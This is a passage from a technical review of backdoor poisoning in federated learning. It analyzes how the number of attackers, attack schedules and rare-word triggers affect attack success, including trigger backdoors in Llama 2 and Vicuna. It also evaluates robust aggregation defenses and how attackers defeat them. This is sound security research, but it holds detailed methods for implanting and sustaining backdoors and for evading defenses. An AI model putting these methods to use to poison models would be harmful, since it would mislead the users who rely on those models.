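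Adding attackers raised ASR in every run of all 30 comparisons, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, for example, ASR at the end of the attack was 51.5% with one attacker and 87.0% with four. The smallest gains were on a simple network for digits, where ASR with one attacker was already so high that it could rise little further. The largest were with 14 attackers compared with one. In the main experiment, which compared four attackers with one, the gains ranged from 7.5 to 64.6 points.

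Splitting the trigger mattered much less. When the split and complete triggers had the same amount of tuning, splitting changed ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Whether ASR rose or fell depended largely on where the pieces were. Splitting brought no consistent gain when the four pieces were close together, as in the original attack, but the split trigger beat the complete one on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs when the pieces were in the four corners of the image.

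On two of the small networks, the split trigger at first trailed the complete trigger by up to 56 points. The researchers had chosen the number of local training passes to suit the complete trigger, and at that setting the split attack often failed to implant the backdoor. The gap disappeared when they used the best of two, four or six passes for each trigger.

Lian and colleagues found the clearest evidence that repetition is what counts when they had a single attacker inject four times. They recreated a setting from the original paper, in which attackers send scaled updates one after another, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. ASR was between 90% and 98% in every version after the last injection, so the differences showed only later. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers with a split trigger kept 8.5 points more ASR than one attacker who had injected once, which reproduces the advantage that Xie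 and colleagues reported. Four attackers with the complete trigger kept 22.8 points more than that lone attacker, and one attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of the four with the complete trigger.

The number of malicious clients therefore matters mainly because it determines how many malicious updates reach the server. Under random selection, an attacker generally needs four times as many clients to submit four times as many updates, but an attacker whose one client takes part in every round can submit an update each round without adding clients.

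All these experiments used only small image patches as triggers and only plain averaging, with five repetitions per setting. Of the 875 runs, 365, including those with 14 attackers and those with the repeat attacker, came after the researchers knew the main results, and the paper treats them as exploratory. However, adding attackers always had an effect in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

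### The same number of updates on two schedules

The experiment also compared two ways of delivering the same expected number of malicious updates. In one, the server drew clients at random for 200 rounds, which gives about 80 malicious updates from four attackers. In the other, all four attackers took part in each of 20 consecutive rounds, which gives exactly 80. Lian and colleagues then removed the attackers and continued training for 100 rounds with only honest clients. The table shows ASR for four attackers with the complete trigger, at the end of the attack and 100 rounds later.

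| Dataset and network | Attack spread over 200 rounds | Attack packed into 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 92.0% → 67.3% | 95.8% → 30.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network | 94.4% → 79.3% | 98.5% → 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.0% → 53.2% | 92.0% → 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 81.1% → 60.8% | 87.6% → 35.1% |

The short, intense attack reached a slightly higher ASR but then lost far more of it. Measuring only at the end of the attack would make this schedule look better, even though the other is better for an attacker who wants a lasting effect. Twelve of the 19 studies in the review report no results from after the malicious updates stopped.

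We can also use these figures to roughly check the dilution model. If we treat ASR as $b$, the fall from 87.0% to 53.2% on ResNet-18 corresponds to a loss of about 0.5% per round, a tenth of the invented value. With $d = 0.005$ and $s$ still at 0.5, the model gives 43% after 200 rounds for one attacker and 79% for four. The measured values are 51.5% and 87.0%, which is fairly close for such a crude model. But the model fails on the schedules, where it predicts that the packed attack would retain 58% after 100 honest rounds and the spread-out attack 48%, while the measured values are 32% and 53%.

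A constant $d$ does not fully capture how firmly the model has learned the backdoor. One plausible explanation is that over 200 rounds the attackers repeatedly implant the backdoor in a changing global model, so the version that survives works with a wider range of parameters. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022), malicious clients used this idea by storing global models from earlier rounds and training the trigger to work on several of them at once. This raised the final success rate in all five settings, by 0.9 to 9.7 points.

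### Raising the local rate or adding clients

An attacker with one client can poison more of that client's data or acquire more clients. The versions of the experiment with four attackers at a quarter of the local poisoning rate allow a comparison, because together those attackers use about as many poisoned samples as one attacker at the full rate but send four times as many updates.

| | One attacker, full local rate | Four attackers, quarter rate | Four attackers, full rate |
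|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples (relative) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Malicious updates (relative) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: ASR at end of attack | 51.5% | 80.6% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: after 100 honest rounds | 17.2% | 45.0% | 53.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network: ASR at end of attack | 29.9% | 70.8% | 94.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network: after 100 honest rounds | 19.0% | 47.3% | 79.3% |

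(The middle column comes from subtracting the average differences that Lian and colleagues report from the results for four attackers at the full rate.)

Spreading the same amount of poison over four clients raised ASR at the end of the attack by 29 points on CIFAR-10 and 41 points on Fashion-MNIST. Quadrupling those clients' local poisoning rate then added only 6 and 24 points, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the quadrupled rate was 5 samples in every batch of 64, or about 8%, so a local rate of about 2% was enough for most of the effect.

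This follows from the product $s q$ in the dilution model. $q$ grows in proportion to the number of clients, while more local poison raises $s$ only until the client's own copy of the model has learned the backdoor, as in the example where the parameter had already reached 1.50.

Zhao and colleagues found the same trade-off when they fine-tuned language models. The lowest local poisoning rate that gave an ASR of 60% fell as the share of poisoned clients rose. When they poisoned every client's data at the same rate, ASR leveled off near 95% once that rate reached 6%. Poisoning 10% of a single client's data had almost no effect, so a high local rate can fail if too few updates come from poisoned clients.

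### Poison spread across honest clients

The clients in that study were all honest organizations that unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker had planted the poison in data sources, for example by posting examples on public platforms or contributing to crowdsourced datasets. This is a realistic concern for language models, whose developers often fine-tune on text they have not checked. Lelle, whose adapters needed poison in about 4% of the training set, cites the study as evidence that similarly low concentrations work in federated training.

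The experiments used two language models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Llama 2, and two sets of factual questions. Ten clients fine-tuned small adapters for 100 rounds. The trigger was either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or a rare string such as "cf". Poison spread across the clients, in less than 10% of the training data, gave an ASR above 85%. At 10%, ASR ranged from 93% to 99.5% across the eight combinations of model, dataset and trigger. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly as the poisoning rate rose.

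A budget stated as a share of malicious clients would be zero here. In the dilution model, $s$ is small and $q$ is 1, because every update carries some of the backdoor. With $s = 0.1$ and $d = 0.05$, the steady state is 0.67, the same as when 20% of updates each implant the backdoor five times as strongly. Only the clean samples within each client dilute the poison.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked the backdoor through training in runs where only some clients held poison. In each round they subtracted the average clean client's update from the average affected client's update, which gave an estimate of the backdoor direction $v$. They then divided the global update $u$ into the part along $v$ and the rest, and took the ratio of the squared lengths, which they call the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio:

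$$\mathrm{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_v(u) \rVert^2}{\lVert u - \mathrm{Proj}_v(u) \rVert^2}$$

This ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined over a long period. The peak came earlier when more clients were affected. Once the model has learned the trigger, the updates of affected clients come to resemble those of clean ones, so the decline does not mean that the backdoor was fading.

The peak rose until about half of the clients were affected, then fell. The authors attribute the fall to the measurement, because the few remaining clean clients make a poor reference. The ratio cannot be calculated when every client holds poison, as in the main experiment, because there is no clean group. The ratio explains the timing of the attack better than its final strength.

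### When malicious updates cancel or reinforce each other

Adding malicious clients helps an attack only if their updates push the model in compatible directions. In *Act in Collusion*, Liu, Man and colleagues (2024) tested three malicious clients under one attacker's control, each with its own trigger and target class. The clients scaled their updates and attacked in different rounds, after the main task had converged.

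When each client trained only on its own backdoor, one backdoor reached nearly 100% ASR and the other two ended at 7% or less on each of three image datasets. According to the paper, the successful backdoor was the one injected last. The updates partly opposed each other, with negative cosine similarity between every pair in the model's last layer.

Liu and colleagues then had each malicious client also train on a few samples of the other two backdoors, keeping the total at 14 poisoned samples in each batch of 64. All three backdoors reached at least 91% on every dataset, and the cosines became positive. The same number of poisoned samples from the same clients thus produced either one working backdoor or three, depending on whether each client also trained on the other backdoors.

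Under this scheme, ASR again leveled off as the local poisoning rate rose. On CIFAR-100, the average ASR of the three backdoors was 37% with 6 poisoned samples per batch, 79% with 8, 93% with 14 and 97% with 22. Clean accuracy fell from 53% to 48% over the same range. The 37% average is misleading because the individual rates were 22%, 86% and 3%.

Adding malicious clients did not always help the attack either. With three to nine, the average ASR stayed at around 90% or higher. With 12 and 15, it fell to about 80%, and clean accuracy dropped substantially. With 18, the attack collapsed and the model became useless for its ordinary task. Each additional client brought another trigger and another target, so the decline shows a limit on how many backdoors one model can hold. It doesn't contradict the finding that more attackers strengthen a single shared backdoor.

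Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, take the opposite approach. They give every compromised client the same pre-trained backdoored model, so that all of them pull the global model towards one point. The attack remains effective with few compromised clients, especially when honest clients hold very different kinds of data, probably because honest updates then agree less with each other and a coordinated minority has more influence. Clients whose data resembled that of the compromised clients were more likely to end up with the backdoor, a difference hidden by an average over all clients.

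### Triggers that averaging barely dilutes

In the dilution model, honest training erodes the backdoor. Some triggers avoid most of that erosion, so a very small malicious share can be enough.

Yoo and Kwak's 2022 rare-word attack is an early example. A language model stores a vector, called a word embedding, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The malicious clients chose strings that almost never occur in ordinary text, such as "cf" and "mn", and trained the backdoor by changing only the vectors for those strings. Honest clients' data rarely contains these strings, so their updates to those vectors are nearly zero. Averaging in these updates shrinks the attacker's change but doesn't reverse it.

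The attack worked on two text classification tasks with what the paper describes as very few malicious clients. On the movie-review sentences of SST-2, a malicious share of 0.1% gave a success rate above 90%. On 20Newsgroups, a set of posts on twenty topics, 0.3% was enough for an adequate backdoor. The percentages need some translation, because the federation had only 100 clients and 0.1% of it would be a tenth of a client. Yoo and Kwak instead inserted one malicious client at fixed intervals. With $m$ clients per round and a malicious share $\varepsilon$, the expected interval between its appearances is

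$$f = \frac{1}{\varepsilon m}$$

With ten clients per round, a share of 0.1% gives one malicious update every 100 rounds, or two in the 200 rounds of training. A share of 0.3% gives one every 33 rounds, or three in 100 rounds.

The server combined updates with a momentum of 0.9, which may have contributed. In its usual form, this carries 90% of each round's step into the next. A vector that no other client changes would then eventually move 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the averaged step, which exactly offsets the division by ten clients. Plain averaging doesn't have this effect, so two updates might not be enough without momentum.

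Older attacks did worse in the same setting. When Yoo and Kwak adapted the distributed attack of Xie and colleagues to text, the backdoor faded between the attacker's appearances, which were ten rounds apart at a malicious share of 1%. Xie and colleagues had let attackers take part every round or two. In the *BackFed* benchmark, Dao and colleagues likewise attribute the distributed attack's weakness under random selection to attackers no longer participating in sync. With model replacement, the model learned neither the backdoor nor the main task. Even the rare-word attack needed a malicious share of 3% to 5% to make a headline-writing model produce one fixed false headline. The output matched that headline exactly in 63% of cases at 3% and 85% at 5%.

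Client share can also matter little when most of the model never changes. *Let's Focus* (Arazzi et al., 2024) studies federated transfer learning, in which the server trains an image model on public data and then freezes the layers that extract visual features. Clients train only the final classification layers. Ordinary patch triggers mostly fail, with ASRs between 4% and 19%, because the frozen layers have not learned to detect them and the attacker cannot retrain those layers.

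The paper's attack therefore builds its trigger from features that the frozen layers already detect. It condenses the typical features of the target class into a patch and places it over the part of the image that most affects the classifier's output. With three attackers among ten clients, ASR was 91% on CIFAR-10, 87% on traffic signs, 73% on a larger set of everyday objects and 72% on house numbers.

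Arazzi and colleagues then varied the share of attackers from 10% to 50%. ASR barely changed on three of the four datasets, but on traffic signs it rose from about 60% to nearly 100%. In a second test, they kept one attacker and increased the federation from 10 clients to 100, which lowered ASR by at most 5 percentage points.

That is hard to reconcile with ordinary dilution, since the attacker's weight fell by a factor of ten. The trigger probably causes many of the misclassifications by itself. A patch full of the target class's features, placed over the original object, could mislead a model that nobody had poisoned. The paper's main comparison reports no ASR for an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from poisoning. If most of it comes from the patch, a defense that removed every malicious update would still leave the model easy to fool.

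## Defenses that depend on an honest majority

As model replacement shows, a single malicious client can move a plain average as far as it likes. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that this holds for every rule that sums the updates with fixed, nonzero weights.

Robust aggregation rules limit the effect of unusual updates. The server usually has no clean data for determining what an ordinary update looks like, so most of these rules use the majority as the standard. Each rule has a breakdown point, the share of malicious updates beyond which it no longer guarantees a sensible result.

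### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median handles each model parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values for that parameter and takes the middle one. Suppose five clients report a change to one parameter, and honest clients send values near 0.02 while malicious clients send 0.50. The median stays near 0.02 if two of the clients are malicious, but it becomes 0.50 if three are.

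| | Honest values | Malicious values | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two malicious clients | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.212 | 0.03 |
| Three malicious clients | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.306 | 0.50 |

With two malicious clients out of five, the median cannot leave the range of the honest values, so sending 500 instead of 0.50 would change nothing. With three, the middle value is malicious, and the attackers can set it to anything. The median is then worse than the average, which at least dilutes their values. With an even number of clients, the median is usually the mean of the two middle values, so five malicious clients out of ten are enough to control it.

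The two attackers still moved the median from 0.02, the middle of the honest values, to 0.03, the edge of the honest range. Yin, Chen and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) that no rule can prevent such influence completely, because the smallest achievable error contains a term proportional to the share of malicious participants.

They also analyzed the trimmed mean, which removes the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values for each parameter and averages the rest. With two malicious clients and $\beta = 0.4$, the server removes two values from each end and keeps 0.03. With $\beta = 0.2$, it removes only one from each end, and the average of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50 is 0.18. So $\beta$ must be at least as large as the malicious share. It must also be below one half, or no values would remain. The rule therefore needs an honest majority.

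The proven guarantee for the median demands more than a majority. Leaving out a small term for skewed data, it requires

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ell}{n(1-\alpha)}} < \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the malicious share, $n$ the number of clients, $d$ the number of parameters and $\ell$ a logarithmic factor. One of the digit classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues used to test FLAME has about 431,000 parameters. With ten clients, the square root of $d/n$ is about 208, so the condition fails even with no attackers at all. The median may still work on such a model, but this theorem cannot show that it does. The guarantee for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to $d$.

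Yin and colleagues tested both rules on 40 machines with similar data, 5% of which trained on mislabeled digits. Clean accuracy was 88.0% without an attack. Under attack, it was 76.8% with plain averaging, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The mislabeled digits had no trigger, so the test shows little about backdoors.

Both rules reduce accuracy more when clients hold different kinds of data. If two of five honest clients hold all the photos of a rare class, they may be the only ones to send large values for the parameters used to recognize it. The median discards those values just as it would discard two attackers' values.

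### Krum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. A simpler rule would pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two colluding clients can defeat that rule. One sends an extreme update that drags the average far from the honest updates, and the other sends an update located at that average, which has the smallest total distance. Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates:

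1. The server chooses $m$, the number of malicious clients it wants to tolerate among the $n$ in the round.
2. For each update, it finds the $n - m - 2$ nearest other updates.
3. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbors, which gives the update's score.
4. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

Up to $m$ of an update's neighbors can be malicious, which leaves at least $n - 2m - 2$ honest ones. The proof requires at least one honest neighbor, so $n$ must exceed $2m + 2$. With ten clients, Krum tolerates only three attackers, one fewer than the median does. The server also has to choose $m$ without knowing how many attackers there are. The analysis of Krum in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) assumes that the server's estimate is less than half the number of clients.

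The guarantee limits how far the chosen update can be from the honest ones, but the chosen update may still be malicious. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound for a slightly adapted version of Krum. The squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average, where

$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{m}{n - 2m}\right)$$

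With ten clients, $\kappa$ is 6.75 for one attacker, 10.5 for three and 18 for four, and it grows without limit as the share of attackers approaches half. A $\kappa$ of 10.5 allows the chosen update to be about 3.2 times as far from the honest average as a typical honest update.

A rough calculation shows how three attackers out of ten can get their update selected. Suppose the honest updates deviate from their average by a distance $s$ in unrelated directions, as tends to happen with many parameters. Any two of them are then a squared distance of $2s^2$ apart. Each is scored on its five nearest neighbors, so its score is about $10s^2$. If the three attackers send identical updates at a distance $r$ from the honest average, each has two neighbors at distance zero and three honest ones at a squared distance of about $r^2 + s^2$, so its score is about $3(r^2 + s^2)$. That is lower than $10s^2$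 whenever $r$ is less than about $1.5s$. The malicious update then makes up the entire step for that round, while under plain averaging the three attackers would have contributed 30%.

Blanchard and colleagues' proof also requires honest clients to agree closely. It assumes that their updates are independent estimates of the same true gradient, and that this gradient is much longer than the estimates' typical error. With ten clients, the gradient must be at least 4.8 times as long as that error if there is one attacker, and 9.1 times if there are three. The true gradient shrinks as a model converges, so the condition is hardest to meet late in training, when many backdoor attacks begin.

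MultiKrum averages several low-scoring updates instead of choosing one. Practitioners often prefer it because it performs better, but no one had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their bounds for MultiKrum are never worse than those for Krum.

### Clustering filters

A clustering filter groups similar updates and discards those outside the groups it trusts. FLAME does this as follows:

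1. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates, using cosine distance. Scaling an update does not change its angle.
2. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for dense groups. FLAME sets the minimum group size to $n/2 + 1$, so at most one group can form, and the server discards every update outside it.
3. The server shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length of all the updates it received.
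4. It averages the remaining updates and adds random noise to the new model.

The honest majority matters in steps 2 and 3. With ten clients, a group needs six members, so four attackers cannot form one on their own. Six attackers could, and the server would then discard the honest updates and average the malicious ones. The median length would also come from the attackers' updates.

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME and earlier rules against an attack that keeps malicious updates close to the global model during training and then scales them up. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), then clean accuracy.

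| | Word prediction (Reddit) | Photos (CIFAR-10) | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% / 22.6% | 81.9% / 89.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Krum | 100% / 9.6% | 100% / 56.7% | 100% / 84.0% |
| Median | 0% / 22.0% | 0% / 50.1% | 0% / 87.7% |
| FLAME | 0% / 22.3% | 0% / 91.9% | 0% / 99.8% |

(Predicting the next word is hard, and clean accuracy on Reddit was only 22.7% without an attack.)

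The median stopped the backdoor on all three tasks, but it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 40 points. Krum was worse than no defense. Nguyen and colleagues explain that rules like Krum removed many honest updates but too few malicious ones, so malicious updates made up a larger share of those that remained.

Another experiment varied the share of malicious clients from 25% to 60%. FLAME kept the attack success rate (ASR) at 0% when fewer than half the clients were malicious, accepted every update at 50%, and failed above that. The results include ASR and detection rates but not clean accuracy.

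*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tries to avoid discarding honest clients just because their data is unusual. It estimates how varied each client's training labels were, since a client that trains heavily on one target class changes the part of the output layer for that class far more than the rest. For each update, DeepSight measures the total change $E_i$ for each class $i$, computes the share $E_i^2 / \sum_j E_j^2$, and counts the classes whose share exceeds 1% of the largest share. This threshold is higher for models with fewer than 100 classes. DeepSight marks an update as suspicious if its count is below half the median count.

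DeepSight then clusters the updates by three measures of how similar their training data was and discards every cluster in which at least a third of the updates are suspicious. Finally, it clips the remaining updates to the median length and averages them.

DeepSight depends on an honest majority partly because its filter marks updates as suspicious when their count falls below a limit of half the median count. Suppose honest updates have a count of 40 and malicious ones a count of 5. If most updates are honest, the median is 40 and the limit is 20, so the filter marks the malicious updates. If most are malicious, the median is 5 and the limit is 2.5, so the filter marks nothing. The clipping length is also a median, so it depends on an honest majority too.

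In the original tests, DeepSight reduced ASR to 0% on both word prediction and intrusion detection, with clean accuracy of 22.6% and 100%, respectively. FLGuard, an earlier version of FLAME, also stopped both attacks, but on word prediction only 20% of the updates it removed were malicious. Krum's accuracy loss on word prediction is uncertain because Rieger and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 22.6%, not 9.6%.

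DeepSight also classified every update correctly on intrusion detection when the malicious client share was raised to 45%. ASR stayed at 0% and clean accuracy at almost 100%. When the local poisoning rate was varied from 5% to 100%, the filter missed malicious updates only at the low end. It missed all of them at 5% and six of 25 at 8% and 10%, but clipping still kept ASR at 0%.

### A safe average is not safe in every round

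These rules see only the clients in the current round, so an honest majority across the whole federation is not enough. If the server draws ten clients at random from a large pool with malicious share $p$, the chance that at least $k$ of them are malicious is

$$\Pr[X \ge k] = \sum_{j=k}^{10} \binom{10}{j} p^j (1-p)^{10-j}$$

Four attackers exceed Krum's limit, and five are half the round.

| Malicious share of the pool | Four or more in a round | Five or more in a round | At least one round in 100 with five or more |
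|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 20% | 12% | 3% | 96% |
| 30% | 35% | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 62% | 37% | over 99.9% |

If 20% of the pool is malicious, the average round has two attackers, but 100 rounds of training will almost certainly include one in which attackers make up at least half. Krum's limit is even easier to exceed, because four attackers in a round are enough. With only 10% of the pool malicious, the chance of at least one such round is 72%.

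Chen and colleagues' figure of 71 malicious clients in 100 applies only to an attack that has to work in a particular round. An attacker who can wait for a favorable round needs far fewer clients.

A single round in which malicious clients are the majority can do a lot of damage. If they all send the same update, the median outputs that update undiluted. The effect is the same as model replacement, but the attackers do not need to scale their updates, so the server has no unusually long update to clip.

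Sampling more clients per round reduces the risk that half or more are malicious. With 100 clients per round, that risk is negligible if 20% of all clients are malicious and about 3% if 40% are.

Experiments can easily miss this problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME with a varying number of clients, drawing 60 to 90 per round from a pool of 100 that included 25 malicious clients. ASR was 0% in every round, and clean accuracy was almost always 100%. Even if all 25 attackers had been drawn in a round of 60, they would have made up only 42% of it, so the test could not have produced a malicious majority.

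Recent defenses still make this assumption. In *FAROS* (2026), by Hu, Hu and colleagues, the server draws clients at random, and the threat model assumes that most of those drawn are honest. FAROS finds the clients whose updates are most alike, treats them as trustworthy and evaluates the others by their similarity to the center of that group. If coordinated attackers dominate a round, FAROS could well choose them as the trusted group. Protection in such rounds requires a standard other than the majority, such as clean data held by the server.

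### Treating similarity as a warning sign

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, dropped the majority assumption because an attacker may be able to create any number of fake clients, known as sybils. They first showed that an attacker can easily overpower plain averaging when each honest client holds different data. In their experiment, ten honest clients each held the images of a different digit, and the malicious clients held images of 1 labeled 7.

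| | No attackers | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of 1 classified as 7 | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on images of 1 | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on the other digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Two attackers were only a sixth of the clients, but they outnumbered the one honest client that held images of 1. An honest majority overall does not protect a class that few honest clients have seen. (This attack changes labels without using a trigger.)

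The FoolsGold defense assumes that clients working towards the same malicious goal send more similar updates than honest clients with different data do. The server compares the directions of the clients' updates, taking earlier rounds into account to reduce the effect of randomness in individual training batches. It then lowers the weight of clients that closely resemble one another. According to *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), FoolsGold also has a pardoning step to reduce false alarms, and it rescales the scores so that the highest is 1, assuming that at least one client is honest.

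FoolsGold has no fixed breakdown point, because adding more identical attackers makes them easier to spot. But it needs every class to appear in at least one honest client's data.

FoolsGold does not reduce a lone attacker's weight, because it treats dissimilar updates as honest and no other client shares the attacker's goal. With ten clients, the attacker has at least the 10% share it would have under plain averaging. If the honest clients resemble one another enough for FoolsGold to halve their weights, the attacker's share rises to 1/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18%.

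Lone attackers are common when the server draws clients at random. In the earlier example with four attackers among 100 clients, 30% of rounds had exactly one attacker and only about 5% had more. Comparing past updates may help link attackers who appear in different rounds, but in a large federation each client appears too rarely to build much of a history.

FoolsGold can also fail against many attackers if honest clients are too similar. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, it reduced ASR to 0% on Reddit, where every user writes differently, with 22.5% clean accuracy. ASR was 100% on both CIFAR-10 and intrusion detection, with clean accuracy of 52.3% and 99.2% respectively. Rieger and colleagues found that only a third of the updates FoolsGold removed on intrusion detection were malicious, which they attribute to honest devices having partly similar data. Krum has the opposite weakness,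 since it works best when honest clients are alike.

### When each peer defends itself

Decentralized federated learning has no server. Each participant, or peer, trains its own model, exchanges it with a fixed set of neighbors and combines the models it receives. Any defense has to run separately at every peer, using only the models from that peer's neighbors.

Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, tested 13 defenses in this setting. Eight came from server-based training and five were designed for peer-to-peer networks. By default there were 20 peers with ten neighbors each, and all of them took part in every round. Three peers (15%) were malicious and poisoned 25% of their data, so the global poisoned share was about 3.75% if the peers held equal amounts. Each honest peer $i$ updated its model by the rule

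$$w_i \leftarrow 0.5\,w_i + 0.5\,\mathrm{AGG}(\text{neighbors' models})$$

where AGG is the aggregation rule under test. The peers also started from different initial models, while in server-based training all clients in a round start from the same one.

To compare the two settings, Bouchiha and colleagues trained models to recognize physical activities from smartphone sensors. They attacked the models with Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. With a server, every defense kept clean accuracy at 94% or higher. MultiKrum, FLAME and a similarity-based defense called SPP held ASR to between 16% and 21%. DeepSight and two defenses based on clipping did worse, with ASR as high as 84%. DeepSight may have done poorly because this task has only six classes, which leaves few labels to count.

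Without a server, average clean accuracy remained acceptable, but the defenses weakened. ASR reached nearly 100% with SPP, DeepSight and one of the clipping defenses. MultiKrum and FLAME also no longer fully controlled the backdoor, especially in larger networks.

The lowest ASR values may overstate the remaining backdoor. They are 16% with six classes and 11% to 13% on datasets with ten, which is about what a model with no backdoor would score if the test inputs included the target class.

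Peer-to-peer training carries the risk of a local majority, where most of a peer's neighbors are malicious even though most of the network is honest. In a ring, where each peer has two neighbors, one attacker supplies half of what an adjacent peer receives. The next table gives the chance of a local majority for a network of 20 peers, assuming each honest peer has ten neighbors chosen at random from the other 19.

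| Malicious peers | Most malicious neighbors possible | Chance that at least half of an honest peer's neighbors are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (15%) | 3 of 10 | 0% |
| 5 (25%) | 5 of 10 | 2% |
| 7 (35%) | 7 of 10 | 22% |
| 8 (40%) | 8 of 10 | 40% |
| 10 (50%) | 10 of 10 | 76% |

A server draws new clients each round, so drawing too many attackers in one round doesn't mean it will draw too many in the next. But in a fixed network, a peer surrounded by attackers faces them in every round.

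However, local majorities of attackers cannot explain the failures at 15%, because no peer had more than three malicious neighbors out of ten, which is within the limits of both Krum and the median. Bouchiha and colleagues offer two other reasons. Each peer receives too few models to identify an unusual one reliably, and once honest peers absorb part of the backdoor, they pass it on, so malicious models begin to look normal.

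Their main experiments tested three attacks, Neurotoxin, A3FL and IBA, on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. A3FL and IBA optimize the trigger itself. The table shows results for the defenses described above. The first figure is the highest ASR among honest peers and the second is their lowest clean accuracy.

| Attack and defense | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, uneven data | GTSRB, similar data | GTSRB, uneven data |
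|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, trimmed mean | 13.8% / 84.5% | 26.1% / 79.2% | 11.0% / 94.3% | 11.5% / 94.1% |
| Neurotoxin, MultiKrum | 12.8% / 84.1% | 20.5% / 74.5% | 6.0% / 92.8% | 77.3% / 89.9% |
| Neurotoxin, FLAME | 14.8% / 84.5% | 23.9% / 77.5% | 10.6% / 93.2% | 6.4% / 93.0% |
| Neurotoxin, DeepSight | 15.5% / 81.0% | 22.3% / 75.7% | 29.5% / 93.4% | 27.7% / 88.4% |
| A3FL, trimmed mean | 25.6% / 84.6% | 41.7% / 79.2% | 42.0% / 94.4% | 39.0% / 93.8% |
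| A3FL, MultiKrum | 37.0% / 83.2% | 77.6% / 73.0% | 4.9% / 94.1% | 85.1% / 92.5% |
| A3FL, FLAME | 40.0% / 83.8% | 43.6% / 76.2% | 4.7% / 94.4% | 36.4% / 93.5% |
| A3FL, DeepSight | 22.1% / 80.8% | 38.6% / 74.7% | 56.0% / 94.2% | 77.4% / 86.7% |
| IBA, trimmed mean | 81.0% / 84.9% | 87.0% / 78.8% | 66.7% / 94.5% | 66.4% / 94.1% |
| IBA, MultiKrum | 77.5% / 83.6% | 79.3% / 71.3% | 4.6% / 94.0% | 84.1% / 92.2% |
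| IBA, FLAME | 87.4% / 84.8% | 88.2% / 76.2% | 10.0% / 93.4% | 67.9% / 93.7% |
| IBA, DeepSight | 67.7% / 81.0% | 78.2% / 74.4% | 49.7% / 93.5% | 55.4% / 89.5% |

These rules need honest clients to have similar data, as MultiKrum's results show most clearly. On traffic signs, MultiKrum held the attack success rate (ASR) of all three attacks to 6% or less when peers had similar data. With the same number of attackers but uneven data across peers, ASR was at least 77%.

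In what appears to be the same A3FL setting with uneven traffic-sign data, plain averaging gave an ASR of 58.4% and a clean accuracy of 94.7%. Six of the 13 defenses, including MultiKrum and DeepSight, had a higher ASR. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' explanation that a filter helps the attacker when it removes mostly honest updates.

Across the 13 defenses, ASR reached at least 50% in 11 of 52 combinations of defense, dataset and data split under Neurotoxin, 18 under A3FL and 40 under IBA. Every defense failed against IBA on CIFAR-10. The main results don't include ASR for an unpoisoned model, so some of that success may come from the optimized trigger itself.

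The results also depended on the shape of the network. On the smartphone-sensor task with no defense, peak ASR ranged from 65.3% in a network of 50 peers with ten neighbors each to 97.8% in a ring. The trimmed mean suppressed the backdoor immediately on five of six network types but never suppressed it on the sixth, where ASR ended at 43.9%.

Bouchiha and colleagues raised the malicious share from 15% to 50% on three of their easier tasks, using a short attack. MultiKrum, FLAME and ABALANCE kept ASR low at shares of 15% to 25%. (ABALANCE is their own defense, in which a peer rejects models too far from its own, with a limit based partly on the median distance.) On handwritten digits, ASR at the end of training was 11% to 12%. On the smartphone-sensor task, ASR was only 20% at a 40% share, but on traffic signs the defenses got much worse above a 33% share, which is roughly where local majorities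 become common in the calculation above. Bouchiha and colleagues don't give clean accuracy when they discuss the sweep and the network types.

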